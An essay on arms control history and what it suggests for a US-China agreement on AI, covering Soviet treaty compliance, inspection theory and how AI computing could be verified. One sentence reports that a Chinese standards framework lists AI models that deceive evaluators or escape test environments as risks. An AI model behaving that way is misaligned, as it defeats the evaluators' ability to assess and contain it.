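If Moscow acted out of self-interest, it should have kept the limits that spared it something worse. The ABM Treaty spared it a missile defense race that it would probably have lost, and the INF Treaty removed the Pershing missiles from West Germany. Self-interest also fits Moscow's handling of the ABM Treaty's radar rule, since it kept the part of the treaty it valued and skimped on a part that cost money. The historian James Cameron describes a joint superpower interest, which Washington had to balance against its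 promises to defend its allies. The two sides could still want different things from an agreement. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), Maurer argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, and that supporters of the ABM Treaty used it to pursue disarmament, stability and American advantage.

The Soviet biological weapons program is hard to explain by national interest, because it served one military directorate and some ambitious biologists far better than it served the state. Defining the Soviet interest afterwards as whatever Moscow did would make the explanation circular.

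The Soviet Union may have broken the germ weapons convention because it had little American restraint to lose by doing so. In most of the other cases, American restraint depended on Soviet restraint. If Moscow had built a national missile defense or kept its SS-20s, the United States could have responded in kind. But Nixon had already given up germ weapons without asking for anything in return, so Moscow could violate the convention without much risk of provoking a new American germ program. This explanation is an inference from the circumstances. No known Soviet document contains this reasoning, and KGB officers were telling the program's scientists that the American program had never stopped.

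The table's seven rows are not enough to establish which explanation is right. They are not independent, since Brezhnev's government signed three of the agreements within seven weeks in 1972. The score also depends on whether the ABM Treaty counts as one agreement or two. Worse, the table lacks the most informative case, a closely inspected treaty that Moscow badly wanted to break, because Moscow would probably not have signed one. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that governments in general tend to sign agreements that ask for little more than they would have done anyway, so a high rate of compliance may reveal little about what would happen under a more demanding treaty.

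### The danger of being watched

A government may also refuse inspectors because it expects the other side to use what they learn. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, build a general theory on this problem. Arming is expensive, so two rivals should usually prefer an agreement that leaves them equally secure for less money, yet such agreements are rare. The paper argues that a government could dispel fears of secret cheating by allowing inspections, but an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

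In their model one state might arm and the other watches. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the first state will comply without letting anyone in if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the banned weapon, and k is the cost of that work. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than under the punishment for getting caught. S is what the two states together save by having a deal, which is the most that cheating can forfeit. τ is the chance that the other state detects work that has not yet succeeded.

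The faster a state could achieve breakout, the better the monitoring has to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that G is 100, S is 30 and k is 1. If a period of secret work succeeds 10 percent of the time, the deal holds as long as the chance of detection is at least 22 percent. If it succeeds 20 percent of the time, the chance of detection must be at least 54 percent.

Sometimes satellites and spies provide enough detection by themselves. If they do not, the first state has to open up, and each further step may improve the other state's prospects in a war or an arms race. Beyond some point, the other state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. If that point comes at 40 percent detection, a deal is possible in the slower case, which needs only 22 percent, but not in the faster one, which needs more than 40 percent.

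The theory fits the treaties between the world wars fairly well. The naval powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but failed to limit armies and aircraft, which would have required inspection. Britain opposed inspection partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

Moscow's resistance to inspections also looks less like a fixed Communist habit than a response to the risk of exposing military secrets. Coe and Vaynman point out that the Soviet Union accepted inspections in Antarctica in 1959, where it had no military secrets to protect, but refused them at home. The Americans had similar worries. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA warned that more thorough inspection would make it harder for Moscow to hide weapons but would expose more American secrets. Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe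 for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and look bad.

Before the INF Treaty, American officials were still asking for inspections anywhere and at any time. Some called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet officers inspect a breakfast cereal factory. The scanner at Votkinsk made less intrusive inspections possible, since it could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet officials watched it closely and later complained that its images were several centimeters larger than the agreement allowed.

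By August 1986, Soviet political leaders had come to think that foreign inspectors would embarrass the generals more than they would endanger the country. At a Politburo meeting that month, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev warned that inspectors would "see all that shame", meaning the weakness and disorder of Soviet divisions in Europe, but the political members outvoted him. Inspection could also give Gorbachev more control over his own military industry.

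Coe and Vaynman's theory explains less about the Soviet record than they suggest. They compare SALT I, the 1972 agreement that capped missile launchers, with a failed American proposal in 1964 to freeze missile forces, and attribute the different outcomes to spy satellites. But American satellites had been photographing Soviet missile sites since the early 1960s. Coe and Vaynman also acknowledge that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer missiles than the United States. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more missile launchers, and SALT I froze that lead, so Soviet self-interest may explain the change equally well.

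The BWC also fits the model awkwardly. The model predicts that an agreement will not hold if satellites cannot monitor it and inspectors are not allowed to check it, and the BWC did not hold. But the model does not explain why governments signed it anyway. They probably signed because it required so little of them. The model is more helpful in explaining what happened later. In 1991, even with the Soviet program exposed, the United States opposed stronger monitoring of the convention, mainly to protect its own defensive research.

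Refusing inspection is therefore weak evidence of guilt, and Iraq shows how dangerous it can be to think otherwise. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs, but he kept obstructing inspectors, especially at his palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. He feared that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him, and he had some reason to, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

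### Gray's paradox

Colin Gray, a strategist who influenced American defense policy for decades, thought arms control failed for a more basic reason than monitoring problems. He argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that states arm because they are political enemies, and that this enmity also keeps them from agreeing on limits that matter. Once they become friends, they can agree easily but no longer need to. Payne's *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2020), an admiring account of Gray's work, quotes his conclusion that arms control "is either impossible or unimportant."

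Gray had earlier attacked the idea that American weapons programs drove Soviet ones and that American restraint would therefore produce Soviet restraint. Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, made the same complaint in 1979: "when we build, they build, when we cut, they build." Biopreparat fits this pattern well, because Moscow enlarged its biological weapons program after Nixon abolished the American one.

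Gray's followers now apply the paradox to China. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) says that Beijing and Moscow want to overturn the existing order while Washington wants to preserve it, so no meaningful limit could suit both sides. Like R Street, he accepts talks but opposes turning them into negotiations. He cites the ABM Treaty as a warning, because the largest Soviet buildup of missiles able to attack American forces came after it. That is a fair criticism of what the treaty achieved, but much of the buildup was legal, so it is poor evidence that Moscow would break a limit it had accepted.

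Some cases in the table don't fit Gray's paradox well. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies in 1972, when American aircraft were bombing Moscow's ally North Vietnam, yet they reached agreements on missile defenses and conduct at sea. Both agreements survived the hostility of the early 1980s. Gray could call the naval rules unimportant, but he could hardly say that of a limit on missile defenses. The INF Treaty is more ambiguous. Relations were improving by 1987, so Gray could attribute the treaty to the thaw. But the treaty was important, because it scrapped missiles that could have reached European capitals within minutes.

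A more general reply draws on Jervis, who argues in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that any theory of arms control has to rest on a theory of what causes wars. If states fight only because their aims conflict, Gray is largely right. But if fear and misreading can also start a war, enemies have a strong reason to limit the weapons that frighten them most, even while their aims conflict. A roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, adds that even critics had to admit the Soviet-American talks reduced suspicion.

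The later treaties on long-range nuclear weapons provide evidence for both sides of the debate. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that Washington and Moscow settled their disputes under the first of these, START I, through diplomacy and a joint commission. Under its successor, New START, Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine. Gray would have predicted this. Both governments still said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits, although without inspections neither could fully confirm that the other did.

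### Wrong accusations

Gray's followers also complain that Washington too rarely accuses other countries of violating agreements. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) writes that American governments are reluctant to confront violations because they want to protect the negotiations. The quiet handling of Biopreparat in 1990 supports this. The Reagan administration, by contrast, accused too readily, and some of its charges have not held up.

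In January 1984 Reagan sent Congress a report on seven questions of Soviet compliance, the first in a series. It said the Krasnoyarsk radar was almost certainly a violation and accused Moscow of keeping an offensive biological weapons program. Both findings were right. It also said that Moscow had taken part in toxin attacks in Asia and had probably exceeded the 150-kiloton cap on nuclear tests.

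The toxin charge dated from September 1981, when Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced physical evidence of attacks in Southeast Asia. Refugees, many of them Hmong from Laos, had described a yellow substance falling from aircraft, followed by sickness and death. An American university laboratory found fungal toxins in a few samples, but British and US Army laboratories could not find them in many others. The yellow spots were mostly pollen. Matthew Meselson and several colleagues argued that the spots were droppings from wild honeybees, which defecate in large swarms, and in 1984 they watched this happen in Thailand. American investigators who reinterviewed some of the refugees found much of the original testimony unreliable.

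The US government has never withdrawn the charge, and a few analysts still believe that Laotian or Vietnamese forces attacked the Hmong with some chemical. Bee droppings explain the spots better than they explain the illnesses. But American officials accused Moscow with far more certainty than the evidence justified.

The charge about nuclear tests rested on a mistake about the rock under the test sites. Seismologists estimate the yield of an underground explosion from the strength of its seismic waves, and the Americans had learned to do this mainly at their own test site in Nevada. The hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the waves than the old, cold rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same size. Published estimates of the difference are typically about 0.35 on the magnitude scale, and a tenfold increase in yield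 adds roughly 0.75. Without any correction, a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have looked like one of about 440.

For years, American agencies corrected too little for the difference in geology between the Soviet and American test sites when they estimated the yields of Soviet nuclear tests. In 1986 the CIA changed its method and lowered its estimates by about a fifth, but the administration still accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. That summer each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, and the results supported the lower estimates.

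False charges also damage a treaty. Coe and Vaynman note that a deal becomes harder to sustain as false alarms become more likely, because a government may be punished even if it complies. The accuser also loses credibility, as Washington did with Meselson before the dispute over Sverdlovsk. To convince skeptics, a government may have to reveal how it got its evidence, which helps the other side hide later violations.

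If the United States had required less evidence before accusing Moscow of violations, it would have caught the biological weapons program sooner, but it would also have made more false charges like the one about nuclear test yields. American intelligence made both kinds of error in the same decade, and its confidence was a poor guide to which charges were true.

### What a signature reveals

Governments rarely have proof of a rival's intentions, so they also judge it by what it agrees to. How much they can learn from a signature depends on the treaty's terms, as an invented example shows. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rival sincerely wants some limit. A sincere government would sign a treaty without verification 90 percent of the time, and an insincere one 80 percent, since nobody could check whether it complied. Among 100 sincere and 100 insincere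 governments, 170 would sign, and 90 of those would be sincere, so a signature should raise the official's estimate only from 50 percent to about 53.

If 70 of 100 sincere governments would accept a treaty that requires intrusive inspection, but only 10 of 100 insincere ones would, then 70 of the 80 that accept are sincere. Acceptance therefore raises the estimated chance that a government is sincere from 50 percent to about 88 percent.

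Refusing inspection is harder to interpret, because sincere governments may also refuse in order to protect secrets. With these numbers, a refusal lowers the estimate to 25 percent. If most sincere governments have such secrets and only 20 percent of them would accept inspection, it lowers the estimate to 47 percent.

The estimate also applies only to the limit it was made for. In 1988 an American official could reasonably have been about 88 percent confident that Moscow sincerely wanted both sides to give up medium-range missiles. The same confidence about germ weapons would have been badly mistaken. Gorbachev gave up his own missiles to get rid of the Pershings, but the Americans had no germ weapons left to trade for Biopreparat.

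## How far China's position resembles the Soviet Union's

Whether Moscow complied with an agreement depended mostly on how easily it could hide a violation, what it would gain from one, and how much American restraint it might lose. The Soviet record therefore helps predict Chinese behavior only where Beijing faces similar conditions. The two governments work in very similar ways, but their positions relative to the United States are much less alike.

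### One party and its secrets

In China, as in the Soviet Union, one party controls the courts, the press and the army. Nobody can expose a secret program without great personal risk. Pasechnik had to defect to tell the West about Biopreparat, and a Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a forbidden training run could go to prison as a spy.

Both governments have also hidden their weapons out of habit. In *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, Wu Riqiang, a nuclear expert at Tsinghua University in Beijing, retells a story from the talks that led to the 1972 agreements. An American general showed the Soviet delegation a map of Soviet missile sites. A Soviet general took him aside and asked him not to do it again, because the Soviet delegation's civilians were not cleared to see that information. Wu writes that China's military transparency is still low,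 and he urges the government to publish the approximate number of its warheads.

Secrecy also adds to American suspicion about AI. Beijing says it cares more about using AI in factories and services than about building a system that can match people at any intellectual task. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that many Americans find this so hard to believe that they wonder whether there is a program "hidden in the mountains somewhere".

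China is also arming quickly, as the Soviet Union did in the 1960s. Wu's *Why Isn’t China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025) counts 320 new missile silos. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) compares hopes of stopping this buildup through arms control to American commentators' mistaken predictions that Moscow would not even want parity.

These similarities make it more plausible that China could hide a violation. They are weaker evidence of whether it would want to, because the Soviet Union had the same features when it kept agreements as when it broke them.

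### A rival that is behind

The Soviet Union was roughly the nuclear equal of the United States when it signed the ABM Treaty in 1972. China trails the United States in AI, though estimates of the gap differ. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Shortly before the Beijing summit in May, McGuire put the gap at eight months. In September, Trump claimed it was at least a year.

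The gap in hardware is much wider. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms do. Chinese companies stay closer to their American rivals than that figure suggests, partly because they use American technology. They buy or smuggle American chips and rent others in foreign data centers. In an April 2026 memo, the White House also accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale, though it did not say that Beijing approved. The Soviet Union built its own missiles, so Washington never had a comparable way to slow it down.

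A country that is behind in an arms race may still agree to limits. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. Moscow would have had to accept controls on its own bomb project while the Americans still had their weapons. It refused, and tested a bomb three years later. By 1963 the Soviet Union still had only about one warhead for every seven American ones, yet it signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which let it go on testing underground. China, which had not yet tested a bomb, refused to sign the treaty and exploded its first one in the atmosphere the next year.

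In these cases the weaker side signed agreements that still let it catch up and refused those that would have kept it behind. The leader also has reasons to avoid limits. During the talks that led to the 1972 agreements, the United States had already tested missiles with several independently guided warheads, and the Soviet Union was about to. According to Wu, Henry Kissinger attached on-site inspection to a proposed ban on these missiles because he knew Moscow would reject it. Neither government really wanted the ban, and both deployed the missiles.

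If Beijing behaves the same way over AI, it will accept incident reports or a ban on a few dangerous uses more readily than a pause that leaves American systems ahead. It would probably most want a limit that stopped the Americans and let Chinese companies catch up, the deal that Dodge and Hochberg fear. Its nuclear policy suggests similar priorities. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (2025) describes China's latest arms control white paper as more concerned with establishing equal deterrence between China and the United States than with arms control.

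McGuire thinks Beijing will not accept meaningful limits while it believes it can catch up, so he recommends that Washington close the loopholes in its export controls and widen the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He prefers this to loosening the controls, letting China draw level and hoping that it complies, or to waiting for a disaster to change Beijing's mind. If American systems frightened Beijing badly enough, he argues, it would see an advantage in a deal that put even modest constraints on those systems. It would also comply, because it would expect superior American AI to detect cheating.

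McGuire writes that the capability of AI models as hacking weapons doubles every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead would make American models four times as capable as Chinese ones, and a 24-month lead would make them 64 times as capable. Nobody can count AI capability the way one counts warheads, so the comparison with 1963 is loose, but Moscow never accepted a limit on its nuclear arsenal while it was anywhere near that far behind.

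The Soviet precedents give this plan only modest support. Stalin responded to the atomic monopoly, the widest American lead of the Cold War, with a crash program. The American lead in missile defense technology did help produce the ABM Treaty, but by then Moscow had enough missiles to bargain as an equal. China can also afford a long race better than the Soviet Union could. The National Interest's *Nuclear No-How* puts the Soviet economy at one-sixth the size of the American one, which is lower than most estimates. China's economy is about two-thirds the size of the American one at market exchange rates.

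Pressure has not worked on China in nuclear arms control so far. In 2020 the first Trump administration's arms control envoy said that the United States knew how to "spend the adversary into oblivion", as the Norwegian scholars Hiim and Trøan (2021) recall in *China’s Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control*. China still refused to talk, and its arsenal kept growing. Wu says that such coercion confirms Beijing's belief that arms control is a political tool. The failure in 2020 is a matter of record, even if Wu, as a Chinese scholar, might be expected to recommend American restraint. McGuire could answer that Washington only made threats that year, whereas chip controls hold China back.

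### The missing Cuban Missile Crisis

McGuire also argues that China has never had a scare like the one that made the superpowers cooperate. He writes that American and Soviet nuclear negotiations "produced zero substantive results until the Cuban Missile Crisis" of October 1962. The hotline and the Limited Test Ban Treaty followed within ten months.

"Zero" is too strong, because in December 1959 the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent and lets each side inspect the other's stations. The superpowers and Britain had also stopped nuclear testing in late 1958, apart from two Soviet tests in the first days, and did not resume for almost three years. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs had designed a monitoring network that they expected to detect most underground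 explosions above five kilotons, with on-site inspections to settle doubtful cases. Wu thinks the three governments came very close to a test ban before the Paris summit collapsed in 1960.

McGuire could reply that none of this required much sacrifice. Neither superpower had weapons in Antarctica. The testing pause was only a voluntary promise. Moscow abandoned it in September 1961 with almost no warning, and within two months had exploded the largest bomb ever tested. Still, the 1963 treaty drew on five years of talks about monitoring and inspection. The crisis made the two leaders want an agreement, and earlier negotiators had already worked out much of what it could contain.

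The crisis also produced less than McGuire's account suggests. Wu agrees that it mattered but says that the 1963 treaty placed no substantive limit on either superpower's nuclear forces. Such limits came only in 1972, almost ten years after the crisis, when Moscow had caught up. Without a missile crisis, Washington and Beijing have already set up a hotline and agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions.

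China has also faced nuclear threats, from the United States during the Korean War and the Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s, and from the Soviet Union during their 1969 border conflict. But the fear in those crises was mostly on China's side, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev each saw that the other could destroy his country, and both wanted rules. Chinese leaders concluded that they needed a bomb, and then a bomb that could survive an attack.

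AI may have given China and the United States something close to a shared fright. The Los Angeles Times reported that quiet talks about an emergency channel began before the May 2026 summit because of "shared alarm in Beijing and Washington". The cause of the alarm was Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that can break into computer systems.

The two governments may have been alarmed about different things. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official who took part in the 2024 talks, told the newspaper that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". That sounds like the fear of the American lead that McGuire attributes to Beijing. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the same article that Chinese officials had found American warnings about losing control of AI a bit abstract.

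Since then Chinese officials have described more of AI's dangers in writing. By September 2026 a Chinese standards committee had published a framework that lists as risks models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or escape from test environments. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed in The Indian Express, points out that the framework is only guidance and gives outside evaluators no right to observe a model during training. The framework is better evidence of shared fear than a summit statement because officials wrote it for Chinese developers, but it would be stronger evidence if developers were required to follow it.

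### What trade changes

American trade with the Soviet Union peaked in 1979 at about $4.5 billion, most of it American grain. American goods trade with China was about $580 billion in 2024. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), a University of Maryland working paper, says the United States and China have more common interests, fewer ideological differences, and much closer economic ties than the Cold War superpowers had. It concludes that both countries could benefit from cooperating to avoid war and arms races.

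The United States and China can each use trade to punish the other. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter stopped most grain sales to Moscow, which bought grain from Argentina instead. Losing American chips would hurt China more, because it has no other supplier that can fully replace them. But China can retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare earths, which American factories need for magnets. Washington suspended some of its own export restrictions in the truce that followed. A president who caught Beijing cheating on an AI agreement might hesitate to start another trade dispute.

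Trade also makes each side's safety proposals harder to trust. The Los Angeles Times suggests that China could use its lag in AI to win concessions in talks, and adds that Washington now thinks the deal that let China into the World Trade Organization put American companies at a disadvantage. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei proposed pacing the development of advanced AI and also called for blocking chip sales to China. Poe Zhao expects Beijing to weigh the competitive effects of such a proposal along with its safety benefits. The United States and the Soviet Union had less of this problem because, as McGuire points out, neither ever helped the other build nuclear weapons.

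According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, Beijing also insists that nuclear issues should not be separated from the broader relationship with the United States. Soviet and American admirals kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, whereas Beijing has suspended military talks because of Taiwan. Greater trade with the United States gives China more to lose by cheating, but it also creates more disputes that could interrupt an agreement.

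### How Beijing reads the Soviet record

Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Hiim and Trøan found the same suspicion in a decade of Chinese writing on nuclear arms control. Many Chinese strategists thought Washington wanted to lock in its superiority and claim the moral high ground.

McGuire writes that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and that they say Soviet concessions in arms control talks weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline. He does not name any texts in which they say this. The first claim matches Hiim and Trøan's account of the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2015), 35 military scholars wrote that edition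 for the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences. The American military's Air University cautions that the textbook is "not a bible of Chinese strategic thinking".

The claim about Soviet concessions is harder to trace. Hiim and Trøan's article does not mention it, so it rests on the word of McGuire, who may have read such texts while in government.

Chinese officers could find Western support for that view. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that Washington used the START talks on long-range weapons to tip the nuclear balance against Moscow, and that the 1991 treaty was a victory for the American idea of stability rather than a compromise. Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020) describes Cold War arms control as partly a way to contain challenges to American and Soviet dominance. China was one of the challengers, and in 1963 the two superpowers and Britain tried to bring it into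 the test ban to keep it from getting a bomb.

Gorbachev conceded a great deal. He stopped insisting on counting British and French missiles, then offered to keep only 100 medium-range warheads worldwide, and finally agreed to keep none, according to Wu. These concessions did not necessarily bring down the Soviet state, which also had a failing economy and restive republics. But even a Chinese officer who rejects that explanation could notice that the side that gave up more missiles came out of the Cold War much weaker.

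In December 2012, soon after he became Party leader, Xi Jinping told officials that the Soviet Union collapsed because Communists there had lost their convictions and the army had been separated from the Party. In the end, he said in the speech, parts of which leaked, nobody was man enough to resist. The next month he criticized the Soviet party for repudiating Lenin, Stalin and its own history. None of the published passages mentions arms control, but they are still relevant to it because Moscow accepted foreign inspectors only under Mikhail Gorbachev, who was willing to embarrass his own generals, and Xi cites Gorbachev's era as a warning.

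David Shambaugh, an American political scientist, surveyed Chinese studies of the Soviet collapse for *China's Communist Party* (2008) and found that Chinese scholars blamed the cost of the arms race, among other causes. A government that believed this would have a reason to limit a new arms race.

The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston gives a more hopeful account of Chinese officials in *Social States* (2008), which follows Chinese diplomacy from 1980 to 2000. Chinese diplomats new to arms control first copied other delegations. To keep up, Beijing had to train specialists, and some of them came to favor arms control. Johnston argues that concern for China's reputation helped persuade it to sign the nuclear test ban in 1996, though the treaty hurt its weapons program and nobody paid it to sign. Wu stresses that the ban locked China's weapons at a lower technical level than those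 of the United States, which had tested far more.

Johnston's evidence ends in 2000, and Hiim and Trøan find that Chinese skepticism hardened during Trump's first term. One Chinese scholar wrote in the army's newspaper that the American withdrawal from the INF Treaty was "entirely logical" for a country that keeps only the treaties that serve its interests. American hawks say much the same about China's approach to treaties.

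Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment thinks that arms control would serve China even though many Chinese strategists distrust it. In an article for an American journal (2020), he called it a way to prevent future security problems. Later that year, in *View From Beijing*, he added that Washington would probably have to take confidence-building steps of its own. He also told The Japan Times (2020) that China viewed the American push for three-way nuclear talks as "purely insincere, hypocritical, and hostile".

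On AI, *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* cites Tong Zhao's view that Chinese strategists are generally skeptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. The article adds that the "unequal treaties" foreign powers imposed in the 19th century make officials wary of deals that might confine China to second place. That history is specific to China, so studying Soviet behavior would not reveal it.

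### Beijing's own use of the precedent

The Soviet precedent may matter most because people in Beijing argue from it too. If Chinese officers believe that concessions ruined the Soviet Union, this can make an AI agreement less likely, even if they have the history wrong and China's position is quite different. In that case, Americans who want a treaty should choose their examples carefully. Bernie Sanders cites Reagan and Gorbachev to encourage a deal with Xi, but Xi is unlikely to want to imitate Gorbachev. The ABM Treaty might be a better example, since Moscow signed it from a position of strength.

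An essay from the Carnegie Endowment suggests that China must be tempted to take Moscow's former place as Washington's main recognized partner in managing global security. A bilateral AI agreement with the United States would give China some of that status.

Beijing's reading of the Soviet record has also changed before. In the late 1970s, when Moscow was China's chief enemy, the *People's Daily* called Soviet disarmament a fraud and compared détente with Munich. Beijing then saw Moscow as cheating and gaining from arms control, whereas in the later reading McGuire describes, Moscow gave too much away. Moscow made larger concessions in treaties it signed between the two readings, but China's interests had changed as well, and its reading could change again.

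Wu uses the same history to argue for more openness. He tells Chinese readers that well-designed transparency matters more than cuts in weapons, although he thinks American-style inspections would endanger a nuclear force that depends on concealment. He recommends that China study verification technology and ask to observe American and Russian inspectors at work. Observing them is no longer possible because the treaty that provided for the inspections expired in February 2026.

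## Whether AI is closer to missiles or to biological weapons

Even if Beijing treated limits on AI exactly as Moscow treated limits on weapons, we would still need to know which weapons AI resembles. American inspectors at Votkinsk could measure a railcar to learn whether it might hold a banned missile, but an inspector in a germ laboratory sees equipment that could just as well be making vaccines. R Street thinks AI inspectors would face the laboratory inspector's problem, and Dodge and Hochberg also expect verification to fail. They are right about some parts of AI, but large computing clusters are easier to count than they suggest.

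### Two properties of a technology

Nearly every weapon has a civilian relative, so dual use alone cannot explain why governments managed to limit missiles but not drones. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They asked how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely. If the technology is everywhere, a close look exposes secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. The two properties combine in four ways:

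- Long-range missiles, from about 1970, were easy to tell from space rockets and had few uses. The superpowers could limit them without inspectors.
- Plants that make fuel for reactors can also make bomb material, but nuclear technology has few other uses. Governments accepted close inspection because it revealed little about the rest of their armed forces.
- Warships are easy to tell from freighters, but navies use them for many missions. Governments limited them between the world wars and left the checking to their own intelligence services.
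- Modern biotechnology, cyber weapons, drones and satellites have many uses that look alike. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", because governments reached almost no agreements there. The main exception is the BWC, which has no verification.

Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the Soviet Union launched satellites and missiles with the same boosters from the same sites, so when Washington proposed a freeze on missiles, it wanted inspectors at both kinds of launch. Moscow refused. By 1971 the missiles were in silos and the space rockets looked different from them, and Washington stopped asking for inspectors. In earlier work, Vaynman and Coe credited spy satellites for the 1972 agreement. The change in the rockets and Moscow's larger missile force are other explanations.

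Satellites moved the other way, because by the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time, even though during the last attempt they were already destroying missiles under the INF Treaty. This contrast is good evidence for the theory because the governments and the years were the same while the technology differed. The evidence is imperfect, though, because Reagan also wanted to keep the option of missile defenses in space.

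Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone because military and civilian systems would differ mainly in their code, and an inspector who read the code could learn about many other weapons and products. They suggest that governments regulate how states use AI rather than which systems they own, though other states could then respond to a violation only after it had done damage.

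Their forecast applies to an agreement that bans military AI and permits civilian AI. Governments could avoid part of the problem by limiting all training of very capable models, regardless of who trains them or why. The INF Treaty similarly banned conventional missiles along with nuclear ones, so that nobody had to inspect the warheads. But inspectors would still have to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work on the same chips, and they would still see valuable secrets.

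### Chips, methods and copies

A company needs training algorithms and a large cluster of chips to build an advanced model. Training produces the model's weights, a long list of numbers that anyone with access can copy. An agreement could try to limit the chips, the algorithms or the weights, which differ about as much as missiles differ from biological weapons. Most of the entries below are judgments.

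| Feature | INF missiles | Germ weapons | Large chip clusters | Algorithms and copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable objects | Missiles and launchers | Few, since a small sample can be regrown | Chips | None |
| Size of facilities | Factories and bases | A laboratory or a large plant | Buildings that draw as much power as a city | An office or a storage drive, though running a model takes chips |
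| Civilian use | Very little | Medicine, farming, brewing | Most commercial AI | Most commercial AI |
| Secrets that inspection exposes | Weapon designs, military readiness | Drug companies' processes, defensive research | Training methods, military work, total computing capacity | The most valuable methods themselves |
| Time from cheating to advantage | Years | Months to years | Hours to months with existing chips, years without | Almost none for a stolen copy, unpredictable for a discovery |
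| Danger to the cheater | Little, apart from retaliation | Leaks, as at Sverdlovsk | Losing control of the finished model | Losing control of the model |

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, describes computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, partly because frontier AI requires it. Proposals usually measure it in units of the H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. One H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that including its share of the server and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 therefore needs about 140 megawatts, as much as more than 100,000 American homes use. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

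Facilities of that size are hard to hide. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think intelligence services can probably track clusters as small as about 10,000 H100s, which would draw around 14 megawatts. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect real difficulty with those below 100.

Advanced chips also depend on very few suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Biological weapons programs never depended on so few suppliers. But China is building its own chip industry, and because of smuggling, nobody outside China knows exactly how many American chips are in the country.

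The comparison with missiles becomes weaker once an inspector is inside a data center. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite pictures as an independent check on what companies disclose, but these pictures do not show what the chips are computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates verification methods by how soon they could work. Inspectors could count chips and set up cameras immediately if governments let them in, but chips that report their location remotely require more engineering.

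Inspectors would also find it easier to confirm what a declared cluster did than to prove that no undeclared cluster exists. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, lists this problem among the main obstacles, though it still describes AI verification as possibly workable. The INF Treaty had the same gap, since inspectors could visit only listed sites. Washington accepted it largely because a few hidden missiles would have changed little, whereas a single hidden AI project might matter much more.

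R Street's comparison with germ research fits algorithms best. A better training method needs no special building, and a researcher can carry it abroad in her head. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a model that takes 100 units of computing today would take one unit in a little over four years, so a cluster too small to notice now could eventually do what requires a conspicuous one today. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

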